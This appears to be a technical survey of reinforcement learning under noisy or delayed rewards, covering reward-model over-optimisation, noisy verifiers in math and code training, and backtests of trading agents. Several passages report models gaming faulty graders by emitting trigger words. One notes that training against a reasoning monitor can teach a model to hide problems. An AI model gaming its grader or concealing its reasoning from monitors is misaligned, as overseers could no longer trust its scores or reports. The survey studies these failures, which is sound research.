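A second signal can also help the agent learn without becoming part of its goal. Jaderberg, Mnih and colleagues (2016), in *Reinforcement Learning with Unsupervised Auxiliary Tasks*, trained agents on 13 levels of Labyrinth, a set of three-dimensional mazes and games. The main policy shared its first network layers with several side tasks, including predicting whether the next frame would bring a reward and learning actions that change the pixels in each part of the screen as much as possible. The pixel task served only to train the shared layers, and the agent never acted in order to change pixels.

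The average score rose from 54% of an expert human's score to 87%, and the agent matched the old version's best score about ten times as fast. Both percentages come from the three best runs in a search over training settings, so a typical run would do worse. Rewarding moments are rare, but the team could make them half of the reward predictor's training examples without distorting the policy's goal, because the predictor affects only the shared features.

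A poorly chosen side task can lower final performance. When the network also had to reproduce the screen image, it learned faster at first but ended with lower scores, which Jaderberg and colleagues attribute to training it on irrelevant details. For a delayed outcome, a natural side task would be to predict an early sign of it, such as first-week listening.

### When an early measure can replace a late outcome

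The podcast service could also train directly on first-week listening. This is safe only under a strict condition, which the statistician Ross Prentice set out for clinical trials in 1989. Among patients with the same early measure, the late outcome must not depend on the treatment. A strong correlation between the early measure and the late outcome is not enough. Irregular heartbeats after a heart attack predict death, but in a trial in the late 1980s, drugs that suppressed them increased deaths.

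A single measure rarely meets Prentice's condition, so Susan Athey and co-authors proposed in 2019 to combine several into a surrogate index. Researchers fit a model to older data, in which the late outcome is known, to predict that outcome from the early measures, and then apply the model to new cases. *Optimizing Audio Recommendations for the Long-Term* (Maystre, Russo and Zhao, 2024) compares the index to a learned value function, and Prentice's condition to the assumption that the current state contains everything needed to predict the future. The temporal-difference target from the first section works the same way.

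The benefit is less noise. Let Y be the late outcome, S the early measures, and m(S) the average outcome among cases with the same S. If Prentice's condition holds, then for any given action

Var(Y) = Var(m(S)) + average of Var(Y given S)

Training an agent on m(S), the outcome predicted from the early measures S, removes the variance that S does not predict. If the early measures explain a fifth of the variance, the noise variance falls by 80%, and comparing two policies takes a fifth as many cases. This assumes that the designers know m accurately, because errors in m are systematic and do not average out over more cases.

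If the condition fails, the prediction is wrong for action a by

average over S after action a of [m(S) − mₐ(S)]

where mₐ(S) is the average outcome when action a came before S. As with any systematic error, the damage comes from differences between actions. Suppose half of all listeners finish the first episode of a crime serial, and half finish that of a celebrity interview show. Those who finish go on to play 10 episodes of the serial but only 2 of the interviews, and the others never return. If past listeners were split evenly between the shows, the average for someone who finishes is 6. The index therefore values both recommendations at 3 episodes, although the true figures are 5 and 1.

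Adding second-week listening to the early measures would probably reduce the error. So would a separate prediction for each show, but this needs 60-day results for every show, and a new release has none. The link between early and late outcomes must also stay the same under the new policy. If the service starts playing first episodes automatically, more people will finish them, and finishing will be a weaker predictor of whether they come back.

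### What selection does to a noisy proxy

Training and selection both favour whatever scores well on the proxy, including cases where the proxy is too generous. Suppose the true values of 1,000 candidate answers follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, and the proxy adds an independent normal error of variance 3. The best answer by true value would be worth about 3.2 on average. The proxy scores have variance 4, so the highest is about 6.5. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, give the formula for what such a score is worth:

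average true value = proxy score · Var(true value) / [Var(true value) + Var(error)]

The winner's average true value is therefore 6.5/4, or about 1.6. Selecting by proxy achieves half of the possible gain, and the winning score is about four times the winner's true value on average. More candidates still help, but slowly. With a million, the winner's average true value would be about 2.4.

Heavy-tailed errors can remove all of the gain from selecting on a proxy. Suppose the chance of an error larger than x is x^(−1.5) for any x above 1. The highest of 1,000 proxy scores is typically above 100, almost all of it error, and the candidate with that score has an average true value of about 0.02. With 10,000 candidates, that average drops to about 0.005. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove the general result in *Catastrophic Goodhart*. If the error is independent of the true value and has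 a sufficiently heavier tail, the average true value falls back to its level without selection as the required proxy score rises. If the error has a sufficiently light tail and the true value has no upper limit, the average true value grows without bound.

Designers often try to limit the effect of errors in a proxy reward by penalising the KL divergence, a measure of how far the policy has moved from its starting point. Kwa and colleagues show that this may not work when the errors are heavy-tailed. A policy can then reach an arbitrarily high average proxy reward by slightly raising the probability of answers whose reward is enormously overestimated, while the divergence stays close to zero.

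They found little sign of this danger in the two reward models they examined. Scores for ordinary chatbot text looked roughly normally distributed. They also searched for text that one of the models overrated. The best example they found was so improbable that producing it 1% of the time would require a divergence of 13, and doing so would raise average reward by only about 0.02. In practice, the errors are probably not independent of the true value, so the reassuring half of the theory may not apply either.

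### Over-optimisation of learned rewards

A reward model is a network that learns from people's choices between pairs of answers and then scores new ones. To measure what happens when a policy is optimised too far against such a score, Gao and colleagues replaced the human judges with a large reward model. They treated its scores as the true objective and used them to label pairs of answers, on which they trained smaller reward models as proxies. They then optimised against the proxies by reinforcement learning and by picking the best of n answers.

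The true score first rose and then fell, while the proxy score kept rising. With d as the square root of the KL divergence, the curves followed

best of n: d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: d(α − β log d)

where α and β depend on the proxy. For best of n, the true score peaks at d = α/(2β) and is back at its starting level at twice that distance. Gao and colleagues chose the first formula from data with n up to 1,000 and then tested it up to 60,000.

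Independent normal errors cannot explain the fall, because under the formula in the previous section a higher proxy score always means a higher average true value. Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to answers unlike those the proxy was trained on. For example, if longer answers were better in its training data, the proxy may keep rewarding extra length after it stops helping. In their experiments, a KL penalty had about the same effect as stopping training early. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the same curve fits methods that train on people's choices without a separate reward model.

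Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, ask how the peak depends on the number of comparisons M behind the proxy. In their theoretical model, true values are normal with standard deviation σ, and a policy with a KL divergence of at most K can gain no more than

σ · √(2 · min(K, log(1 + 2pM)))

where p is the share of all possible answers that are relevant to a given question. Once K exceeds the logarithm, moving further from the starting policy cannot raise this limit. More comparisons raise it, but very slowly. With p = 1, going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises it by 37%.

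The tests used a 70-billion-parameter model as the true objective and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters to choose the best of up to 8,192 answers. For the smallest proxy, a curve based on √(log M) explained 99.2% of the variation in peak true score, compared with 99.0% for log M and 80.3% for √M. That result barely distinguishes the two logarithmic forms, although √(log M) fit better for the larger proxies when the labels had no noise. The slow growth persisted when random noise changed a third of the labels. The tests did not include human judgements or policy training.

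Designers can also stop raising the proxy score at the point where the true score starts to fall. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) includes a comparison method that uses trial runs to find this point, then trains the policy to reach that proxy score while staying close to the starting policy. Finding the point requires measurements of the true objective, which designers lack when outcomes are late.

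### Training on a measure or only watching it

The podcast service's cancellation count is informative as long as unhappy listeners cancel and happy ones stay. If the service starts rewarding its agent for fewer cancellations, the agent may find better shows, or it may learn to recommend serials whose cliffhangers fall just before the billing date. Both reduce cancellations, so the designers can no longer tell from a low count which one happened. Similarly, training a language model against a monitor that reads its written reasoning can teach the model to hide problems instead of fixing them.

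The counter-argument is that leaving a signal unused wastes information. To see how much, suppose the selection example had a second proxy whose errors also have a variance of 3 but are independent of the first proxy's.

| Use of the second proxy | Winner's true value | Winner's score on the second proxy |
|---|---|---|
| Only recorded | 1.6 | 1.6 |
| Averaged with the first for selection | 2.0 | 5.1 |

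Selecting on both proxies raises the winner's true value by about a quarter, but the designers then see scores of about 5.1 on each proxy and cannot tell from these scores that the true value is only 2.0. If they keep the second proxy out of the selection, its score for the winner is right on average, provided its errors are independent of the first proxy's. A second grader that shares the first one's bias toward long answers will overrate the same winners.

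When several signals are available, designers can train on most of them and hold one back, preferably one whose errors have different causes from those of the training signals. They can also use the held-back measure sparingly, for instance to choose between five finished policies. If all five are equally good, the highest score will overstate the winner's true performance by about 1.2 standard errors on average, so the winner needs a fresh measurement. As a compromise between training on a measure and holding it back, designers can train the agent to predict the measure as a side task, which gives it no reward for raising the measure.

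Recording a measure can affect the outcome. *Active Measuring in Reinforcement Learning With Delayed Negative Effects* (Gao, Xu and colleagues, 2025) considers health apps that ask users how they feel. The answers help the app decide when to send encouragement, but frequent surveys tire people and can make them less responsive later. In this method, the agent decides at each step whether to send a message and whether a survey would be useful enough to justify its later negative effects.

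## Experiments with known amounts of reward noise

Researchers can measure how much damage noisy training rewards do by adding the noise themselves. They start with a task whose reward is correct, corrupt that reward at a chosen rate, and train one agent on the corrupted version and another on the original. They then score both agents on the correct reward, so the comparison is free of the noise that makes two trading policies hard to tell apart. The weakness is that most experiments flip rewards at random, while real graders tend to repeat the same mistakes.

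### Corrupted rewards in simulated control

Early experiments used simulated control tasks and games. In 2018, Romoff and colleagues trained a network to predict the average reward of each state and action, and gave the agent the prediction instead of the noisy reward. This reduces variance, but it assumes that the noise leaves the best policy unchanged. Wang, Liu and Li dropped that assumption in 2020 for rewards that take only a few values. They used a table of how often each true reward is recorded as each possible value. Inverting the table gives replacement rewards that equal the true ones on average.

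Chen, Zhu and Perrault (2025), in *The Distributional Reward Critic Framework for Reinforcement Learning Under Perturbed Rewards*, extended this to continuous rewards and an unknown table. Suppose a robot's reward lies between 0 and 10, a range divided into five intervals of width 2, and corruption can move a reward from one interval to another. One action has a true reward of 7.3, but 40% of the time the sensor records it three intervals too low, as 1.3, so its average recorded reward is 4.9. Another action has a true reward of 5.3, which the sensor always records correctly. An agent that learns from averages will prefer the second action, however much data it has.

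Chen and colleagues train a network to predict the probability that the recorded reward falls in each interval, given the state, the action and the next state. Their method treats the most likely interval as the true one and shifts the recorded reward there, so a reading of 1.3 for the first action becomes 7.3 again. This works only if the correct reading is the most common one. If the sensor were wrong 60% of the time, the method would shift the correct readings down to 1.3.

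As the agent improves, it starts to earn rewards that were rare in the network's training data, and an ordinary classifier tends to assign these to one of the common intervals. Chen and colleagues therefore penalise a wrong prediction more the further it is from the recorded interval. A second version of the method also estimates the number of intervals, by training several networks with different numbers and finding the point where finer intervals stop increasing the prediction loss.

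One of the new methods had the highest return, or came within 5% of it, in 44 of 48 combinations of task and corruption. The best earlier method did so in 11. All 48 combinations used the interval corruption that the new methods assume. Under continuous noise that fits the earlier methods' assumptions, the new methods did about as well as the earlier ones.

### Graders that mark answers right or wrong

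Much of the recent work concerns language models that solve mathematics or programming problems. A program called a verifier compares the model's final answer with a reference answer, or runs its code on tests, and returns a reward of 1 or 0. Researchers call this reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards.

Verifiers can make two kinds of mistake: false negatives, where a right answer gets a reward of 0, and false positives, where a wrong answer gets a reward of 1. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of each. A rule-based checker expected the fraction 448/15625 and rejected the equivalent decimal, 0.028672. A language model acting as judge accepted a solution whose answer boxes were empty.

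Let FP be the share of wrong answers that the verifier accepts and FN the share of right answers that it rejects. A wrong answer then has an average recorded reward of FP, and a right answer has one of 1 − FN. A single formula covers both:

average recorded reward = FP + (1 − FP − FN) · true reward

Solving for the true reward gives the correction:

corrected reward = (recorded reward − FP) / (1 − FP − FN)

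With FP = 0.1 and FN = 0.2, a recorded 1 becomes 0.9/0.7, or about 1.29, and a recorded 0 becomes −0.1/0.7, or about −0.14. The verifier accepts 80% of right answers, so their average corrected reward is 0.8 × 1.29 − 0.2 × 0.14 = 1, which matches their true reward. It accepts 10% of wrong answers, so their average is 0.1 × 1.29 − 0.9 × 0.14 = 0, which also matches their true reward.

The correction increases variance when the verifier is poor. With FP = 0.4 and FN = 0.5, the corrected rewards are 6 and −4, so a single verifier error changes the policy a lot. The formula also assumes that FP is the same for every wrong answer and FN is the same for every right one.

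### Why GRPO cancels the correction

The correction subtracts one constant from each reward and divides by another. GRPO cancels both constants when it subtracts the group's mean and divides by the group's standard deviation. In the earlier example, where three of five answers were accepted, the advantages are about +0.8 for accepted answers and −1.2 for rejected ones, with or without the correction.

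Cai and colleagues point this out and change GRPO to avoid it. They divide by a fixed or slowly changing number instead of the group's standard deviation, and they subtract the average corrected reward of the other answers in the group. Most of the correction still cancels, because subtracting the average removes the first constant again and leaves the advantages of the uncorrected reward multiplied by 1/0.7. That factor acts like a higher learning rate, and AdamW, their optimiser, largely cancels it too. The main change from ordinary GRPO is therefore the missing division by the standard deviation. They do not test uncorrected rewards without that division, which would be a useful control.

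They also propose a forward correction, which needs only FN. It multiplies the gradient of each accepted answer by FN and that of each rejected answer by FN − 1, which are 0.2 and −0.8 here. The average weight is 0.8 × 0.2 − 0.2 × 0.8 = 0 for right answers and 0.1 × 0.2 − 0.9 × 0.8 = −0.7 for wrong answers. Training therefore makes wrong answers less likely, which makes right answers more likely.

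These weights are the recorded reward minus a constant baseline of 0.8. A constant baseline does not affect the average direction of the updates, so that direction would be right even if the value of FN were wrong. Cai and colleagues acknowledge this and say that the baseline matters because batches are finite and GRPO limits the size of each update. The baseline also lets the model learn from questions on which every answer fails, which plain GRPO ignores. The forward correction does this by making all of those answers less likely.

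### Results of the corrected training

Cai and colleagues first flipped rewards at random with FP = 0.1 and FN = 0.2. They report that both corrections performed nearly as well as training on clean rewards. In a harder test on Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, FP was 0.2 and FN was 0.05 or 0.45, depending on the answer's format. Average accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks was 20.3% before training and 17.6% after uncorrected training. It was 31.2% after training with the backward correction derived above and 31.9% with the forward correction.

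The large gap is puzzling if the uncorrected reward already pushes the model in the right direction on average. Uncorrected training also damaged unrelated skills. After training with randomly flipped rewards and no correction, a Llama model's accuracy on school science questions fell from 73.9% to 43.9%, while both corrections kept it near 74%. This drop suggests that the uncorrected runs were unstable, and that the change in how the method scales its updates may have helped more than the estimate of the noise.

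With real verifiers, nobody knows FN in advance. Cai and colleagues estimate it by "appealing" a random 10% of the rule checker's rejections to a small language model. Suppose the rule checker accepts 400 answers in a batch and the small model overturns 10 of the appealed rejections. Because only 10% were appealed, that suggests about 100 false negatives, so FN is 100/(100 + 400), or 20%. If the small model wrongly accepts some answers, this estimate is too high. The table gives average accuracy in per cent on the six benchmarks.

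| Model | Before training | Rule checker | Language-model judge | Rule checker with appeals | Appeals and forward correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 20.3 | 31.6 | 27.0 | 30.1 | 33.7 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 45.2 | 50.8 | 49.6 | 51.2 | 53.2 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 12.6 | 15.9 | 8.7 | 14.1 | 17.3 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 25.2 | 41.1 | 29.6 | 39.3 | 43.1 |

The forward correction added 1.4 to 2.4 points to the rule checker's result. It raised the share of problems solved at least once in eight attempts for two models and slightly lowered it for the other two. Appeals alone did worse than the plain rule checker for three of the four models, perhaps because they replaced some false negatives with false positives.

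### When learning proceeds, stalls or reverses

The quantity 1 − FP − FN, which divides the correction, also determines whether training works at all. Statisticians call it Youden's index, J. It is the verifier's acceptance rate for right answers minus its acceptance rate for wrong ones. Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, follow the probability p that a model answers a given question wrongly. In the simplest case, with one right and one wrong answer, GRPO changes p at a rate proportional to

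−(J/σ) · p²(1 − p)²

where σ is the standard deviation of the recorded rewards. If J is positive, wrong answers become rarer and eventually disappear. At J = 0, there is no average change, because the verifier accepts right and wrong answers equally often. If J is negative, training makes wrong answers more common until the model gives no others. FP = 0.1 and FN = 0.2 give J = 0.7, while FP = 0.6 and FN = 0.5 give J = −0.1.

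The title refers to the claim that noise changes the rate of learning but not its final result, as long as J stays positive. Rad and colleagues estimate that training takes about twice as long at J = 0.5, but their equation gives a larger slowdown late in training. With a perfect verifier, σ shrinks towards zero as the model's answers become uniformly right, so dividing by σ speeds up learning. False negatives keep σ from shrinking. At FP = 0.1 and FN = 0.2, reducing p from 50% to 1% takes about three times as many updates as with a perfect verifier, and reaching 0.1% takes about nine times as many.

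To test the threshold, Rad and colleagues trained Qwen-2.5-3B to write Python programs and flipped the test results at various rates. Accuracy on new problems rose when J was positive and fell when it was negative. Gupta and Joshi (2026) list some of the final scores in *Checking the Checkers*, a review of 58 studies. The model scored 20.8 after training without flipped results. At J = 0.3, it scored 16.0 when most errors were false negatives and 14.6 when most were false positives.

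The equation predicts both differences. With a fixed number of updates, slower learning means a lower score. If a model is right only 20% of the time, it learns about 30% faster with FP = 0.1 and FN = 0.6 than with FP = 0.6 and FN = 0.1, because σ is smaller, although J is 0.3 in both cases. Gupta and Joshi add that training may never reach the clean result if it penalises drift from the starting model, because the policy then settles at a point that depends on J.

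Real verifiers can come close to the threshold. Cai and colleagues checked two of them on 500 answers from Qwen2.5-Math-7B. The rule checker wrongly rejected 52 answers and wrongly accepted none. A language-model judge wrongly rejected 81 and wrongly accepted 168, so it was wrong about half the time. These counts are out of all 500 answers, whereas FP is the share of wrong answers accepted and FN is the share of right answers rejected. If half of the answers were right, the judge's FN was about 0.32 and its FP about 0.67, so J was almost zero.

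### Training on labels that are really wrong

In *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, Zhu and Kang (2026) dispute some researchers' conclusion that noise hardly matters. Shao and colleagues had reported in 2025 that on MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, a model trained entirely on wrong reference answers scored within 5 points of one trained on clean data. Zhu and Kang argue that many of these answers were right. Shao's team had taken answers from Qwen2.5-Math-7B that a checker had rejected, but some problems have several valid answers and the checker missed some equivalent forms. In a random sample of 20 supposedly wrong answers, eight were right.

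Zhu and Kang cleaned the data as follows:

1. They asked a stronger model, GPT-5 Pro, to find every valid answer to each problem.
2. A symbolic checker compared each "wrong" label with these answers.
3. GPT-5 judged whether any remaining label was equivalent to a valid answer in another form.
4. They checked 100 random judgements by hand, added any mistakes they found to GPT-5's instructions, and repeated the process on a new sample.

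This removed 16.4% of the labels and left 12,769 problems. The last manual check found no mistakes in 100, so the judge's error rate is probably below 3%. The first sample fits poorly with the 16.4% figure, because if only that share of the labels had been right, a sample of 20 would have contained eight or more right labels only about 1% of the time.

Zhu and Kang trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on the cleaned set of wrong labels. It scored 9 points lower on MATH-500 than after training on correct labels, and 8.5 to 10 points lower on two groups of competition problems. It did no better than a model rewarded only for putting its answer in a box. When they mixed wrong labels with correct ones, the drop in accuracy grew steadily from 1.5 points at 10% wrong labels to 9.8 points at 100%.

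These labels are especially harmful because they are the model's own mistakes. Suppose the model answers a question correctly 30% of the time, makes one particular mistake 40% of the time and makes other mistakes the remaining 30%. If the label is that particular mistake, the verifier rejects every right answer and accepts four in seven wrong ones. J is then −0.57 for this question, and training makes the mistake more common. Zhu and Kang observed that the model earned 149% more reward on the wrong labels than on the right ones, since it was already more likely to give those answers.

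They then tested five improved algorithms with half of the labels wrong. These included the forward correction with the true noise rates, and Dr. GRPO, which drops the division by the standard deviation. The other three change how training selects groups of answers or limits the size of updates. None beat plain GRPO by more than 2 points on every benchmark, and all five scored 3.1 to 7.3 points below training on clean labels. The 2-point criterion is strict, since an algorithm could gain 5 points on one benchmark and still not meet it. But the algorithms also didn't increase the share of problems solved within several attempts.

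The forward correction's failure is unsurprising because it uses a single FN for the whole dataset, while the verifier here is perfect on half of the questions and rewards the model's own mistakes on the other half. If all questions were like the one above, J would be −0.57 on every wrongly labelled question but would average about 0.2 across the dataset.

Mistakes by human annotators did similar damage. Zhu and Kang took 600 examples from BIRD, a dataset for translating questions into database queries, and corrected the 62% that contained errors. Five models with 32 to 685 billion parameters scored 5.7 to 12.1 points lower after training on the original examples than after training on the corrected ones. The forward correction did not consistently help here either.

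### Why the robustness results differ

The studies' results differ less than their titles suggest. Gupta and Joshi describe experiments by Lv and colleagues, who reversed all rewards for a random share of questions. With rewards reversed for 40% of questions, Qwen2.5-7B reached 72.0% on MATH-500, compared with 75.9% without noise, a loss of almost 4 points. Zhu and Kang found a similar loss on the same benchmark, just over 3 points, for the best algorithms with half of the labels wrong. Lv and colleagues emphasise that the model started at 4.8% and kept most of its gain, while Zhu and Kang focus on the loss caused by noise.

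The same noise rate can also describe different situations, so it is hard to interpret without both error rates. Reversing half of all rewards makes FP and FN both 0.5, so J is zero, and Lv and colleagues saw no learning at that rate. When half of the labels are wrong, the verifier still accepts about half of the right answers but far fewer of the wrong ones, so J stays positive and the model keeps learning.

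J does not explain every result. Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when Lv and colleagues reversed the rewards for 30% of questions, even though J was 0.4. Plesner and colleagues found that flipping every reward in up to 15% of groups lowered scores by less than 2 points, while flipping the rewards of 10% of individual answers lowered them by 3.0 to 4.7. GRPO's normalisation may explain this difference. If all 16 answers in a group are right, flipping the whole group's rewards leaves every advantage at zero, but flipping one answer's reward gives that answer an advantage of about −3.9. In experiments by El Mansouri and colleagues, random flips lowered scores by 0.2 to 30.7 points, depending mainly on the model. They trained without GRPO's usual limit on the size of updates, and restoring it recovered about 6 points in a short test.

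### Gains from meaningless rewards

Some models improve even when the reward contains no information. Shao and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with random rewards, and its accuracy on MATH-500 rose by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points with correct rewards. According to Gupta and Joshi, Llama and OLMo2 models gained little or got worse with random rewards, and Qwen's gains mostly disappeared on AIME 2025, a newer set of competition problems.

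Shao and colleagues attribute the gains to the way GRPO limits updates. If no probability may rise by more than 20% in one update, a word with a probability of 0.01 can reach only 0.012, while one with a probability of 0.9 can reach 1. Random rewards can therefore push the model towards what it already tends to do. For Qwen, this includes working through problems in the style of computer code, which happens to help with mathematics.

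Other researchers suspect that Qwen had already seen the test problems. When given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B could complete the rest for 54.6% of the problems, compared with 3.8% for Llama-3.1-8B. In the same study, only correct rewards gave stable gains on new problems. A third group disputes both explanations, because it found gains in models outside the Qwen family and calculated that the effect of the update limit is too small to matter. Gupta and Joshi consider the question open.

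An improvement on an old benchmark is weak evidence that the reward was informative. Random rewards and format-only rewards make good controls, preferably tested on several model families and on problems written after the models were trained. In Gupta and Joshi's review, 44 of the 46 studies that train a model use Qwen.

### Errors that the model can learn to trigger

Gupta and Joshi conclude that the structure of grading errors matters more than how often they occur. A model cannot learn to cause random errors, but if a systematic error depends on a word or format the model can produce, training may teach it to produce that word or format.

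Egashira and colleagues added false positives to a correct checker for arithmetic tasks. When the checker also accepted any answer containing the word "python", accuracy ended at 0.6%, compared with 85.6% after clean training. When it accepted any answer that opened with "Certainly", accuracy levelled off at 64.3%. A trigger that worked only half the time did not cause this kind of damage, because using it raised the reward too little. The loss of accuracy depended on how much a trigger raised the reward and how often the model wrote it before training.

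The error rates at the start of training give little warning of this. Suppose 1% of wrong answers contain the trigger word and the checker is otherwise perfect. FP is then 0.01 and J is 0.99. Once the model puts the word in every answer, FP is 1 and J is 0, so right answers no longer get a higher reward than wrong ones. Designers have to measure error rates on the model's current answers throughout training to notice the change.

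Real judges have similar weaknesses. In one experiment that Gupta and Joshi describe, a language-model judge tended to accept answers that began like reasoning. After a model was trained against this judge, 94% of the model's outputs were just "Thought Process:". Checkers that wrongly reject answers also change a model's behaviour, though usually with less harm. For example, one model learned to answer in Chinese when its checker rejected answers in English.

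Not every systematic error leads to exploitation. Some programming benchmarks have tests that let faulty programs pass. In one study, training on such benchmarks raised the recorded reward by about 8 points but hardly changed accuracy on new problems, and the model did not learn to rely on the faulty tests over 800 training steps. Zhu and Kang's wrong labels did not lead to exploitation either. Each one rewards a particular answer to a particular question, so no single trick exploits them all, and accuracy falls gradually as the number of wrong labels grows.

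The correction formula does not protect against a trigger, because every answer that contains it still earns the full 1.29. Gupta and Joshi found no test of either correction against such errors. Egashira and colleagues tried replacing the faulty checker with a correct one at regular intervals. When they used the correct checker at every tenth step, runs that would otherwise have plateaued permanently were only delayed. Preventing collapse required using it at every second step, and even then the model kept writing the trigger.

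## Trading agents tested on past market data

Nobody can remove the noise from market returns, and researchers have only one record of past prices to learn from. They usually test a trading agent with a backtest, training it on one period and simulating its trades over a later one. For example, they might train an agent on prices up to the end of 2018. On each day of 2019, the agent then picks a portfolio using only information available to a trader that morning, and the researchers calculate from the recorded prices what that portfolio would have earned.

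Researchers can use past prices to calculate what any portfolio would have earned, even one that nobody held. They can therefore train the same agent with several rewards and compare the results over the same days. This assumes that the agent's orders would not have changed the prices.

### One history and many attempts

Five years contain about 1,260 trading days, but perhaps only one crash and one recovery. Researchers often train an agent several times from different random seeds, but every copy trades through the same history, so the spread between seeds shows only how much training varies. With daily returns, the standard error of an annual Sharpe ratio is roughly 1 divided by the square root of the number of years, which is about 0.45 for five years and 1.7 for four months. Comparing two agents on the same days reduces the error in the difference between them, as in the earlier 25-year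 example, but only if their returns are correlated.

Trying many strategies makes the best one look better than it is. Suppose researchers test 100 independent strategies, all with a true Sharpe ratio of zero. Over five years, the best of them will reach about 2.5 × 0.45 = 1.1 on average. *Backtesting Trading Strategies with GAN To Avoid Overfitting* (2022) describes a rule by Bailey and colleagues that uses this effect to set a minimum length for a backtest. To keep the best of N worthless strategies from averaging more than a Sharpe ratio of S, researchers need

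years = (E_N / S)²

where E_N is the average maximum of N draws from a standard normal distribution. With S = 1, this is 6.3 years for 100 strategies and 10.5 years for 1,000.

Attempts add up quickly in reinforcement learning, because if researchers pick the best result, every reward, algorithm, setting, seed and stopping point they tried counts as an attempt. *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Cryptocurrency Trading* (2022) reports that many authors were tempted to go back and forth between the training and test periods, so information from the test leaked into the design.

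Bailey and colleagues also proposed a way to estimate how often picking the past winner fails. *What survives honest evaluation?* (2026) applies it to trading strategies that a language model discovers:

1. Divide the history into 16 blocks.
2. Use eight blocks to find the best strategy and the other eight to test it.
3. Record how the winner ranks among all candidates on the test blocks.
4. Repeat this for all 12,870 ways of choosing eight blocks out of 16.

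The probability of backtest overfitting is the share of splits in which the winner ranks at or below the median. It is about 50% for strategies that differ only by luck. The calculation must include every strategy the researchers tried, and *What survives honest evaluation?* enforces this with a log. A low probability shows that the ranking persists, but all the strategies may still lose money. The 12,870 splits also reuse one history, so they cannot show how the strategies would perform in a different kind of market.

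In *Semantic State Abstraction Interfaces for LLM-Augmented Portfolio Decisions*, Yerra and Allam (2026) used a language model's scores of news articles to pick among 30 large stocks from the NASDAQ-100 index. The rule returned 307% over 2019–2023, compared with 244% for holding all 30 equally. But when they divided the stocks into three groups by amount of news coverage, the rule did worse in every group than holding the whole group. Raising the trading cost from 0.1% to 0.2% also removed the overall advantage.

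Yerra and Allam conclude that the rule had happened to choose from the right group. But their figures also conflict. Holding the three groups of ten returned 300%, 380% and 352%, so holding all 30 equally should have returned about 344%, more than the rule earned. Another weakness is that the scores came from GPT-4o in 2024, and its training data may already have included how these companies had fared.

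### Does a reward win on the measure it targets?

Profit is the obvious reward for a trading agent. Researchers often use the log return, the logarithm of the ratio of today's wealth to yesterday's, because these daily rewards add up to the logarithm of total growth. The main alternative is the differential Sharpe ratio, the per-step reward described in the section on risk measures. *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Optimal Portfolio Allocation* (2026) uses it partly because two older studies found that maximising it gave more consistent returns than maximising profit.

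*Deep Reinforcement Learning in Factor Investment* (Liu and Yang, 2025) compared the two, along with a differential downside ratio that counts only losses as risk. The agents set monthly weights for the 200 largest US stocks and could bet against some of them. Each agent trained on ten years of data and traded for the next year, then the window moved forward a year. The test ran from 2000 to 2020. The table gives the total return and Sharpe ratio for two algorithms, proximal policy optimisation (PPO) and deep deterministic policy gradient (DDPG).

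| Training reward | PPO: return | PPO: Sharpe | DDPG: return | DDPG: Sharpe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log return | 24.6% | 0.94 | 6.3% | 0.42 |
| Differential Sharpe ratio | 6.3% | 0.41 | −0.9% | 0.03 |
| Differential downside ratio | 22.6% | 0.85 | 8.2% | 0.62 |

The differential Sharpe ratio produced the lowest Sharpe ratio with both algorithms. With DDPG, the downside reward beat log return on every measure, although Liu and Yang write that log return was consistently the best reward. They suggest log return works well because the agent's inputs are also a kind of return. The differential Sharpe ratio depends on running averages of the agent's past profits, which the inputs did not include.

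The choice of algorithm mattered about as much as the choice of reward. Each result is a single portfolio, averaged over five networks, so the table does not show how much luck contributed. By the paper's formula, the returns are totals for all 21 years, so even the best is only about 1% a year.

Karzanov, Gulcehre and colleagues (2025), in *Regret-Optimized Portfolio Enhancement through Deep Reinforcement Learning and Future Looking Rewards*, worked with a simpler choice. Every two trading days, the agent divided its money among shares, government bonds and a conventional 60/40 portfolio of shares and bonds. Their own reward is based on regret, which here means the return the agent missed:

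average return of the agent's allocation − average return of the oracle's allocation

Both averages cover the next 14 trading days. The oracle's allocation is the one with the best Sharpe ratio in hindsight, after trading costs. Training can use this hindsight because the prices are on record.

The agent's current choice does not affect the oracle's return over the next 14 days, so the oracle works like a baseline. Apart from the choice's effect on later trading costs, the reward favours the allocation with the highest return over that period. Although the Sharpe ratio is part of the reward's name, it has little influence on what the agent learns.

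Karzanov and colleagues compared this reward with the differential Sharpe ratio and with a drawdown reward from an earlier study. A drawdown is a fall from the highest value so far, and the maximum drawdown is the largest such fall. They trained 20 agents for each of three periods. The table gives average test results for 2015–2019, 2020–2021 and 2022–2023, in that order.

| Training reward | Annual return, % | Sharpe ratio | Maximum drawdown, % |
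|---|---|---|---|
| None (fixed 60/40) | 5.6 / 10.5 / −2.6 | 0.80 / 0.87 / −0.18 | 12.2 / 21.6 / 22.5 |
| Differential Sharpe ratio | 5.3 / 9.3 / −2.4 | 0.87 / 0.88 / −0.18 | 10.4 / 17.8 / 21.5 |
| Drawdown | 4.1 / 7.2 / −3.8 | 0.92 / 0.83 / −0.37 | 7.3 / 13.4 / 22.4 |
| Regret | 6.4 / 12.8 / −0.7 | 0.86 / 0.84 / −0.01 | 10.8 / 26.6 / 20.5 |

The regret reward, which is mostly a reward for return, had the highest return in all three periods. The drawdown reward had the smallest drawdown in two of them. The differential Sharpe ratio had the best Sharpe ratio only in 2020–2021, and only by 0.01. Rewarding agents for a specific measure therefore worked for return, usually worked for drawdown, and hardly worked for the Sharpe ratio. The Sharpe ratio may be harder to target because it divides one noisy estimate by another.

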